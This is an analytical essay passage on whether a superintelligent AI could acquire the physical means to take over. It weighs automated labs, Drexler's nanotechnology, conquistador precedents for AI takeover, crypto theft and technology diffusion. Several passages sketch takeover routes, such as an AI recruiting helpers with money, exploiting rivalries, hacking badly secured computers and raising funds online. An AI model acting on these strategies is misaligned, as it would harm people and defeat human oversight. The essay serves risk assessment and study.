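Robots can take over much of the work that defeated the novices. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of making proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, without growing living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds in which GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5. A plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each.

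| Round | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 used only what it had learned in training | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | Results of the first round | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | Internet, a computer, fuller data and the best existing paper; staff improved the DNA and cell extract | Large improvement in both |
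| 5 | 62 | Results of the fourth round | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | Selection of designs by how well GPT-5's reasoning scored on a checklist that experts had written | Similar cost per mixture, much higher yield |

The best recipe made the test protein for \$422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of \$698. So many things changed in the fourth round that nobody can say how much of that round's improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. There is some evidence that the reasoning helped, because GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients central to the record-holding recipe before anyone showed it the paper. But the project had no comparison group, such as a human team or an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots.

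People still did a good deal of the work. They wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the materials, and adjusted the stock solutions after reading in GPT-5's notes that supposedly identical mixtures were giving very different results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed experienced operators and demonstrated the improvement on only one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced clearly visible amounts of six.

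The project is a success for AI in science, but it hardly shows that thinking can replace experiments, since it tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. GPT-5 didn't shorten the roughly 20 hours each mixture needed. Instead, the laboratory ran many mixtures at once, which is the parallel method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Smith and colleagues note that most of such a laboratory's costs are for materials, not staff. An AI with many ideas and little money would therefore be unable to buy enough chemicals to test them all.

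*LabApprentice* (November 2026) reversed this division of work, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing and running the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. Together, the two projects cover most of the steps in a simple experiment, though neither AI did all of them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues more broadly that language models "inherit rather than replace" the engineering that automated laboratories need. These laboratories are also expensive and suit only some kinds of work, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

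An AI could save far more if it chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them. Some evidence suggests this already happens. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two from his own knowledge and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of his did. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only five drugs. If luck alone had decided who picked the two that worked, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time.

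A broader test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), found that current models are weakest at choosing experiments. It gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. All five together met 47 per cent of the criteria about what a result was, but only 21 per cent of those that required a choice. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

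GPT-6 Astra seemed to have the knowledge it needed. Reilly and colleagues chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence that pointed the model to the relevant evidence without stating the answer. It then got all five right. A more capable model might not need the hint, so this weakness could be temporary. The test is also small, its makers sell this kind of task to AI companies, and it counts the laboratory's actual decision as correct, so an agent that thought of a better experiment would lose marks.

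### Molecular nanotechnology

A shortage of means would hardly matter if thought alone could produce machines that build almost anything from air and sunlight. The engineer Eric Drexler set out a theory of such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and hoping that they join up. Drexler proposed placing each piece exactly where it belongs, a method called mechanosynthesis. His designs include a gear of about 3,500 atoms. He calculated that tiny factories using this method could copy themselves in about an hour and join together to build large objects.

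Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea by pointing to living cells. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside every cell, ribosomes follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, some of which make other materials, including bone and wood. Nature is probably far from the limit of what is possible, because evolution can only make small changes that are useful straight away, and because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are much weaker than the bonds in diamond. They suggest that an AI could start with ribosomes and use proteins to make more precise tools that work with stronger materials.

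This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it is little help in estimating how many experiments it would take to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares' best guess is that the problem is mostly a "cognitive challenge" and that the testing won't take very long. They also accept that a first idea for a complex new design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", and engineers usually find such issues by testing.

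The blogger titotal, who ran the chess experiment against Stockfish, doubts that simulation could replace those tests. An exact simulation has to follow the quantum behaviour of the electrons, which gets exponentially harder as particles are added. Describing 50 particles that can each be in two states takes about $10^{15}$ numbers, and describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, and the computing time for a common one grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. If 100 atoms take an hour, Drexler's gear would take nearly five years. Faster approximations exist, but all of them make errors, and researchers need experiments to learn where the errors matter.

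A good designer can avoid some of this by choosing parts that are easy to analyse. Drexler did so when he planned computers made of sliding diamond rods, which he considered easier to analyse than electronic ones. Careful calculations can still contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a later estimate of how fast such machines could multiply that turned out to rely on a false assumption in *Nanosystems*.

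titotal's other objection is that the steps between today's laboratories and Drexler's factories are missing. Researchers can push single atoms around with the tip of a microscope, but nobody has built anything like the gear. Proteins normally work in water, while Drexler designed his diamond-building tools for a vacuum, so a route that starts with ribosomes needs intermediate machines that nobody has designed in detail. Every new ribosome also comes from a cell that already has ribosomes, and the first diamond-building machine would have no such parent.

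Yudkowsky and Soares accidentally strengthen this objection when they explain why evolution never produced an arm that places single atoms. The arm is useless until it is complete, so natural selection had no half-finished versions to improve. Unlike evolution, an AI can plan ahead, but it too would learn little from testing half an arm. It would have to get many untested parts right at once or invent a series of simpler machines that each worked well enough to learn from. A superintelligence might manage either, but nobody has shown that it could in days or without a well-equipped laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this technology out of their book's takeover story, in which the AI depends on laboratories and equipment that people have already built.

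## Historical cases of small groups that gained large resources

Small groups have occasionally taken control of what much larger societies had built. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean each started with between about 170 and 1,700 soldiers and gained empires or ports far richer than anything they had brought.

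Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought these men into the debate about AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued that they won with only a modest advantage in technology and strategy, so an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage either.

### Three conquests

| Campaign | Own force at the start | Opponents | Means gained, in order |
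|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 to 15 horses, a few cannon | An empire of several million people, with over 200,000 in its capital | Interpreters, allies, a captive ruler, the soldiers sent to arrest him, more ships and arms, a huge allied army |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168 men, 62 of them on horseback, 4 cannon | An empire of 8 to 10 million | A captive ruler, a ransom, reinforcements, allies, the capital |
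| Afonso, Goa, November 1510 | About 1,700 Portuguese, 34 ships | 8,000 to 10,000 men, 200 cannon | Local allies, the port, a fortress, taxes |
| Afonso, Malacca, 1511 | About 1,500 Portuguese, 800 Chinese and Indian auxiliaries, 16 ships | About 20,000 men with thousands of guns | Help from foreign merchants, the port, a fortress, taxes |

Cortés sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission. After landing, he scuttled his ships so that his men couldn't retreat and marched towards Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him briefly and then joined him. He entered the capital as a guest and later imprisoned its ruler, Moctezuma. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his landed on the coast to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Soon afterwards the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards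 out, killing 400 to 600 of them.

Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats built for fighting on the surrounding lake, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to one.

Pizarro needed three attempts to conquer the Incas. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* describes a first voyage in 1524 that ran into bad weather, and a second in 1526 that ran out of supplies, after which only 13 men agreed to go on with him. They reached a rich Inca town, and Pizarro went home to ask the king for a licence to conquer the country. He got the licence but no money, so he and his partner had to raise it themselves. Many of his soldiers bought their equipment on credit.

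When Pizarro returned in 1532, the Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Atahualpa's subjects paid a ransom of about six tonnes of gold and twice as much silver, but Pizarro had him executed anyway. Pizarro then took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Inca factions that had opposed Atahualpa.

Afonso had the most support from home. He governed Portugal's possessions in Asia for the king, who wanted to control the spice trade by seizing the ports it passed through. Timoji, an Indian privateer, urged him to attack Goa and contributed about 2,000 men. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Portuguese Malacca*, Hindu merchants helped him at Malacca because they hoped to increase their trade.

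### Was the advantage modest?

Kokotajlo points out that armoured Spaniards could still be killed, that their gunpowder was scarce, and that some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. He then imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. The warriors would have known the country much better than Cortés, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast.

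On this view, an AI might need only better software for drones, hacking and propaganda to take over, along with about the same advantage in cunning over us that Cortés had over Moctezuma. It would not need molecular machines. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the AIs might end up ruling both groups.

Kokotajlo had based the essay on Wikipedia articles, so he later wrote down predictions and tested them against a 1,400-page history. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* he reports that most of them held up. Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of Mexico. But William Prescott wrote that history in the 1840s. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books, most of them written to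 correct the picture Prescott popularized of a few resourceful Europeans defeating vast empires. A book from that tradition was likely to confirm Kokotajlo's predictions whether or not they were true.

Modern historians give native people much more of the credit. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. In this account, the Aztecs lost to a large coalition in which the Spaniards were the smallest group.

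Kokotajlo can accept nearly all of this, because he already says the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. A planner with few means that persuades 100,000 people to fight beside it has done what the "do more with less" argument predicts. The remaining dispute is over who was using whom. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think they were using Cortés, and they found out only later that Spain would break its promises.

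The historian Camilla Townsend disagrees with Kokotajlo about technology. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she thinks the technological gap was so large that either Cortés or some expedition soon after him was bound to win. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. The Spaniards were almost invincible on open ground. Cortés recorded the first death among his men several weeks and many battles into the campaign to retake Tenochtitlan.

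Restall is more sceptical about weapons. According to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, he thinks the long steel sword was decisive, rather than guns or horses. The Aztecs had no steel, so the Spanish still had a technological advantage on this account.

Technology also helps explain the alliances. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala asked for peace. Townsend thinks the ten ships that brought men and supplies between mid-1520 and early 1521 mattered more than any weapon, because they showed the local towns that more Spaniards would keep coming. Many allies deserted after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, but they came back around the time another ship delivered gunpowder and crossbows.

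This is a problem for Kokotajlo's thought experiment, because his 500 local warriors would have had no ships arriving behind them and might have failed for lack of reinforcements, not cunning. But Townsend's evidence supports his point about experience. In July 1520, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels while the Aztecs had no settled name for the people who had taken these objects.

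### Disease, and the case of Afonso

Several readers told Kokotajlo that smallpox, not skill, had defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. He replied that Cortés was already inside the Aztec capital when the disease reached central Mexico with the force sent to arrest him, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He added that even if smallpox had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over.

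That last point assumes that an empire's strength is proportional to its population. In Peru, smallpox did its worst damage by killing the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Lakeman puts the wider death toll at about 200,000 out of perhaps ten million, while others put it at more than half the population. If the low figure is right, Pizarro still faced a populous empire, but its army had spent four years fighting itself.

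Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease played no part in Afonso's success. This is true, and it shows that a small force can succeed without an epidemic. But Afonso's goal was much easier than Pizarro's. Subrahmanyam and Parker note in *Arms and the Asian* (2008) that Asian armies already had steel swords and firearms, so 168 men with 67 horses could not have brought down the Mughal Empire. The Portuguese advantage lay in ships with heavy guns and fortresses that a small garrison could hold.

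In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman goes further and argues that Europeans in this period had no general military superiority. They deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and controlled the sea partly because those states cared little about it. When a major power did care, the Europeans could lose. In 1522 a Chinese coastal fleet beat six Portuguese ships near the Pearl River, destroying one and capturing another.

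Afonso's campaigns show that a small force with an advantage in one field can seize valuable places whose most powerful neighbours aren't very interested in defending them. An AI might find similar openings, such as badly secured computers. But Afonso's king sent him ships every year, which makes him a poor model for an AI acting alone.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose unusual successes. He says the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for every success. The first claim is true, but several failures count against the second. Pizarro's own first two voyages failed. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition of some 110 men on the coast of Yucatán. An attack on Calicut failed in January 1510. Afonso took Goa early that year, lost it within months and recaptured it that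 November. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to his rivals.

The clearest comparison is Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 400 people and marched inland with 300 of them, nearly twice as many as Pizarro had in Peru. They had horses, armour and steel. However, Narváez had sent his ships ahead to look for a harbour and never saw them again. He had no interpreter who could speak to the local people, and his men took food and hostages from towns that might have become allies. He had hoped to find plenty of gold in the territory of the Apalachee, who attacked him repeatedly. The starving Spaniards ate their horses, melted down their stirrups to make nails, and built five boats to travel along the coast. Narváez disappeared at sea, and only four of the 300 reached Mexico, eight years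 after the landing.

Experience didn't always help either. Pedro de Alvarado had fought beside Cortés and then led the conquest of Guatemala, so he had as much practice at conquest as anyone alive. Dyck describes how Alvarado set off in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, lost many of his people in the Andean snow, and arrived to find that Pizarro's partner had got there first.

Even a willing helper could turn on the newcomers. In 1570 the Spanish sent a Jesuit mission to Virginia with Paquiquineo, a local man who had lived among the Spanish for years, as its translator. The New York Review of Books recounts that he waited until the ships had left and then led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans.

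These examples show that failure was common but not how common, because they are as hand-picked as Kokotajlo's. A reader of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* urged him to look at European failures as well as successes. To get a fair base rate, a historian would have to list every expedition of, say, fewer than 2,000 people that tried to take over a much larger society between 1492 and 1600, without first looking at how each one ended. The historian would also need a fixed test of success, such as still holding the territory ten years later, and a record of what support each expedition had. Pizarro copied Cortés, so the two shouldn't count as independent cases. Some expeditions that vanished completely would be missing from the list, making the success rate look too high.

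A low success rate might still be worrying. If 50 expeditions each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 92 per cent. Spain could keep trying because its failures did the crown little harm and seldom warned the next target. But a failed attempt by an AI would probably put everyone else on guard.

### Able people without local knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their power to shared culture. He supports this with cases of able people who lacked the local knowledge they needed, such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who left Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Their expedition was one of the best equipped the country had seen, with camels from India and food for two years.

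Burke, Wills and two companions got almost to the north coast. One died on the way back, and the other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, a few hours after the men waiting there had left. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, but seem to have missed some of the steps that made it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and Burke and Wills died around the end of June. By then Burke had driven some of the Yandruwandha away by firing his gun. The third man, John King, lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him in September.

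Wills was a trained surveyor, and he kept careful notes on his own decline without working out the cause. An AI could look up a plant's chemistry, but it would be in Wills's position if the crucial step were a habit nobody had written down. King solved the problem by staying close to people who knew what to do. Cortés did the same, and this was the main difference between him and Narváez.

### Wealth gained through software

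Conquerors had to be physically present, but an AI might begin by getting money online. On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about \$1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft until then. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered the program so that Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer. When the staff approved it, they gave the hackers control of the wallet that held the cryptocurrency.

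Banks have been harder to rob than cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2016, North Korean hackers tried to move almost \$1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank by sending forged instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Bank employees became suspicious and blocked most of the transfers, but the thieves still got away with \$81 million. At Bybit, nobody could stop the cryptocurrency payment once staff had signed it.

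Stolen cryptocurrency is difficult to spend on machinery. North Korea is under heavy sanctions, so it can't simply order machine tools from a German manufacturer. It relies on brokers, many of them in China and South-East Asia, to turn the coins into cash, and on smugglers to bring in goods. United Nations experts reported in 2024 that North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts help pay for its nuclear weapons. But the state already had the factories, engineers and uranium mines, and it also trains the hackers and protects them from arrest. An AI without a state's support would have to find protection and factories elsewhere.

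Bitcoin is a better example of starting from nothing. Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in October 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Miners, the people whose computers keep the shared record of transactions, receive new bitcoins in return. Nakamoto is thought to have mined about 1.1 million bitcoins on ordinary computers in the first year or so. At the October 2025 price peak, these would have been worth more than \$100 billion.

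Nakamoto never had to buy the hardware that made bitcoins valuable. Miners bought it because the software rewarded them, and by 2025 researchers at Cambridge estimated that they were using about half a per cent of the world's electricity. But the machines belong to the miners, and most can do only the calculation that mining requires, so Nakamoto couldn't have used them to make motors or run an AI.

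Even a large hoard of bitcoins was worth little at the start. In the first well-known purchase, in May 2010, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. When supporters of WikiLeaks wanted the organisation to accept bitcoins that December, Nakamoto asked it not to, because he thought the attention could destroy the project while it was still small. He had stopped communicating by the following spring, leaving volunteer programmers to maintain the software. If he tried to spend his fortune now, anyone could see the coins move, and most large exchanges would want to know who he was.

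### Why other people supplied the means

In all of these successes, other people supplied most of the resources the group lacked, and many of them could have refused. The simplest reason they helped was that they expected to profit. Merchants sold armour to Pizarro's men on credit, miners bought computers to earn bitcoins, and brokers took a share of North Korea's stolen coins. None of them had to share the planner's goal or know what it was. An AI with some money could recruit people in the same way.

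Rivalry was just as important in the conquests. The Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs, Timoji wanted the Sultan of Bijapur out of Goa, and the losing side in the Inca civil war wanted revenge. Each saw the newcomers as a way to deal with a nearer enemy. Refusing them was also dangerous for a town acting alone, since its neighbours might accept and the Spanish horsemen might burn it down. An AI could exploit rivalries between companies or countries, but an AI on a rented server, without armed force, would at first find it much harder to punish people who refused.

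The rulers had the most power to refuse but misjudged what they were dealing with. Atahualpa had a victorious army nearby and saw little danger in 168 strangers. Moctezuma was better informed. Townsend thinks he let Cortés into the city because he knew that the Spaniards won battles in the open and that heavy losses so close to his capital would encourage his subject peoples to revolt. Bybit's staff had the power to stop the theft but didn't know it was happening.

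Better information would have helped the Incas, who might have stayed behind their forts if they had known what happened in Mexico. People have been arguing about dangerous AI for decades, and warnings now spread in minutes. But warnings may not be enough if some people who hear them still gain by helping the AI. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI named North Korea as the culprit and published a list of addresses holding the stolen coins. Many companies blocked those addresses, but at least one exchange, eXch, had already turned down Bybit's request for help. Within a month, the thieves had converted most of the coins into bitcoin.

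## How long inventions have taken to be built and to spread

Merchants sold Pizarro's men armour that smiths already knew how to make. A planner who needs a new kind of machine must get somebody to build it for the first time, and often has to find the tools and train the workers too. Once the first machines work, the rest of the economy usually takes decades to adopt them. An AI that wanted a single motor factory would care mostly about how long the first machines take to build, but sceptics often rely on evidence about how long adoption takes.

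### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage is famous for machines he never finished. In 1821 he was checking hand-calculated astronomical tables and found so many errors that he wished a steam engine had done the work. He then designed a *difference engine*, which would calculate tables using only addition. For example, the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart. Those gaps grow by 2 each time, so a machine that can only add could continue the list.

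The British government paid for Babbage's first engine. According to Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, it cost £17,470, about as much as 22 steam locomotives. The engineer Joseph Clement made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts. In 1833 he and Babbage fell out over payment for moving the workshop, and the project collapsed.

Historians often blamed Babbage's failure on Victorian engineering, which they thought couldn't make the parts precisely enough. Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, led a team that tested this by building Difference Engine No. 2, a later machine that Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849. They used modern machinery but made the parts no more precise than Clement's surviving ones, which matched one another to within two thousandths of an inch. In November 1991 the three-ton engine completed its first full calculation without a mistake. Precision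 hadn't been the obstacle, and the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with his failure as technology did.

Babbage also had plenty of money for most of the project, but he had no way to carry on without Clement. The Science Museum faced a similar crisis in June 1990, when the company that was about to build its engine went bankrupt. The museum hired the company's two engineers the next day and posted orders for the parts that afternoon. It could do this because it had complete drawings and many other firms could make the parts.

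Better thinking would have helped Babbage in some places. Swade's team found that the mechanism for carrying tens couldn't work as Babbage had drawn it, and fixed it by reversing some parts. They could see this fault on paper, so a superintelligence would presumably have avoided it. But the assembled engine kept jamming for months, and the team could trace the jams only by running it. Even parts made to the same drawing by computer-controlled tools needed adjusting by a few thousandths of an inch.

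Babbage's story also contains two examples of doing more with less. His second design needed only a third as many parts as his first, yet calculated to ten more digits. And in 1843 Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about his work, completed a smaller difference engine with a wooden frame, using hand tools and a primitive lathe. They succeeded by attempting something less ambitious. When Babbage offered the government his second design in 1852, it gave him no encouragement, perhaps because ministers remembered the first one. An AI that wasted its backers' money might also struggle to get funding for a cheaper second attempt.

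### The factories behind the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had far more money than Babbage, and spent most of it on factories. The project had cost about \$1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent, while a single plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly seven times as much.

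The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the atomic bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), he quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure the same way. German physicists understood much of the theory, but Germany never came close to setting up industrial production.

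If a superintelligence had done all the Manhattan Project's research for free, including the work at Los Alamos, it would have saved less than 8 per cent of the total cost, by Brookings' figures. Better thinking could have saved more, though, because nobody knew at the start which way of making fissile material would work, so the government built several kinds of plant at once, including back-up heavy-water plants that it hardly used.

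A planner who knew in advance that plutonium would work could have skipped the uranium plants. Hanford and Los Alamos together accounted for about a quarter of the project's cost, excluding shared expenses such as raw materials, so perfect foresight might have cut the cost by up to three-quarters. The planner would still have had to spend more than \$460 million and build most of Hanford.

The United States could easily afford the Manhattan Project. Brookings estimates that the government spent over three times as much on tanks during the war. Better planning would mainly have saved the country time, but a planner without a state's resources could not have afforded even the cheapest version of the project.

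### Know-how that nobody has written down

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and haven't written down. For instance, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they keep their balance.

The best-known study of the importance of tacit knowledge in weapons is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The two University of Edinburgh sociologists argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. People who wanted them again would have to reinvent some of what the first designers had learned.

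MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bombs. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* explains that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of one design in June 1945. The Soviet Union had some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

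This doesn't show that a lack of know-how caused all of the delay. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, and the American figures suggest that producing the material was most of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and also that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon reasonably quickly. Their strongest evidence may come from Los Alamos. Before the laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy. It eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists hadn't expected.

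Chip making shows how much such knowledge matters in civilian industry. A modern chip goes through around a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of the chips work, but at 99.99 per cent about 90 per cent do. A habit that makes a single step slightly more reliable is therefore valuable, and the engineers who have it may not know that it matters. Intel's engineers couldn't always tell which details were important, so in the 1990s the company copied its successful factories exactly, down to the plumbing.

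The Taiwanese company TSMC knows as much about making chips as anyone, but it still had trouble building a factory in Arizona. It began construction in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough local workers with the skills to install its equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The factory began large-scale production in late 2024. The shortage of local skills delayed TSMC by months rather than decades because the company already employed people with those skills.

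Groups that have to hide are much worse off. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and an estimated fortune of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and it spent years trying to make weapons that could kill on an enormous scale. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far short of the harm the cult wanted to do. Aum was also badly organised, and it rushed because it expected a police raid, so a more capable planner might have achieved more with the same means. But secrecy would have made it hard for any planner to recruit experienced people or ask them for advice.

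MacKenzie and Spinardi note that a designer's unwritten knowledge is lost when the designer dies unless it is passed on, which usually takes years of working side by side. Unlike the people in these cases, an AI could pass what it learned to its copies, so it might need to acquire such knowledge only once, though it would still need a machine to practise on.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electric motors

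Most of a technology's benefits may take decades to arrive, even when it works and people know how to use it. The economic historian Paul David made this point in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", as History News Network recounts. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that the same had been true of electricity.

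Electric motors first drove factory machines in the early 1880s. But in 1900 they supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put the machines within reach of a shaft.

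When factory owners did buy electric motors, they typically used each one to turn a shaft for a whole group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory's layout much as it was. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

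David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factories were slow to electrify mainly because the old ones still worked, and scrapping them wasn't profitable until new ones offered a large enough saving. This changed after about 1914, as bigger power stations sold cheaper electricity, the end of mass immigration made labour more expensive, and businesses in the 1920s invested heavily in new plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output for a given amount of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades.

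Much of this delay wouldn't affect a newcomer. An AI building its first factory would have no old shafts and belts to write off, so it could use the best layout from the start. Henry Ford used some individually powered machines in his new Highland Park plant before the First World War, years before most of American industry did. But even a newcomer in 1890 would have had to generate its own electricity or pay a high price for it, because large power stations didn't exist yet.

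### How long countries wait for new technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded when most of these technologies arrived in each country, so Comin and Hobijn worked it out from how quickly their use grew. In a simplified version of their model, a country that adopts a technology in year $T$ uses an amount $y_t$ (on a logarithmic scale) in year $t$, where

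$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\ln(t-T).$$

Because of the last term, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The term adds $c/10$ to the growth rate ten years after adoption, but only $c/50$ after fifty years. If growth in use is still slowing sharply in one country but is nearly steady in another, the first country probably adopted the technology later. Comin and Hobijn estimated $b$ and $c$ from American data, assumed they were the same everywhere, and looked for the adoption year that best fitted each country's data. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption years were 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

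The method often fails. In the working version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average delay in adoption in that version is 47 years and the median is 35, so some very long delays pull up the average. They also found that the delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

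Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
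| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The delay has fallen, but these figures probably exaggerate the fall. Data on 4G end in 2023, so no country could show a delay of more than 14 years, and countries that hadn't adopted it by then don't count towards the average. The measured delay also depends heavily on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but for most of the next 37 years people were waiting for better and cheaper batteries. Much of that delay came from unfinished engineering, which a superintelligence might speed up.

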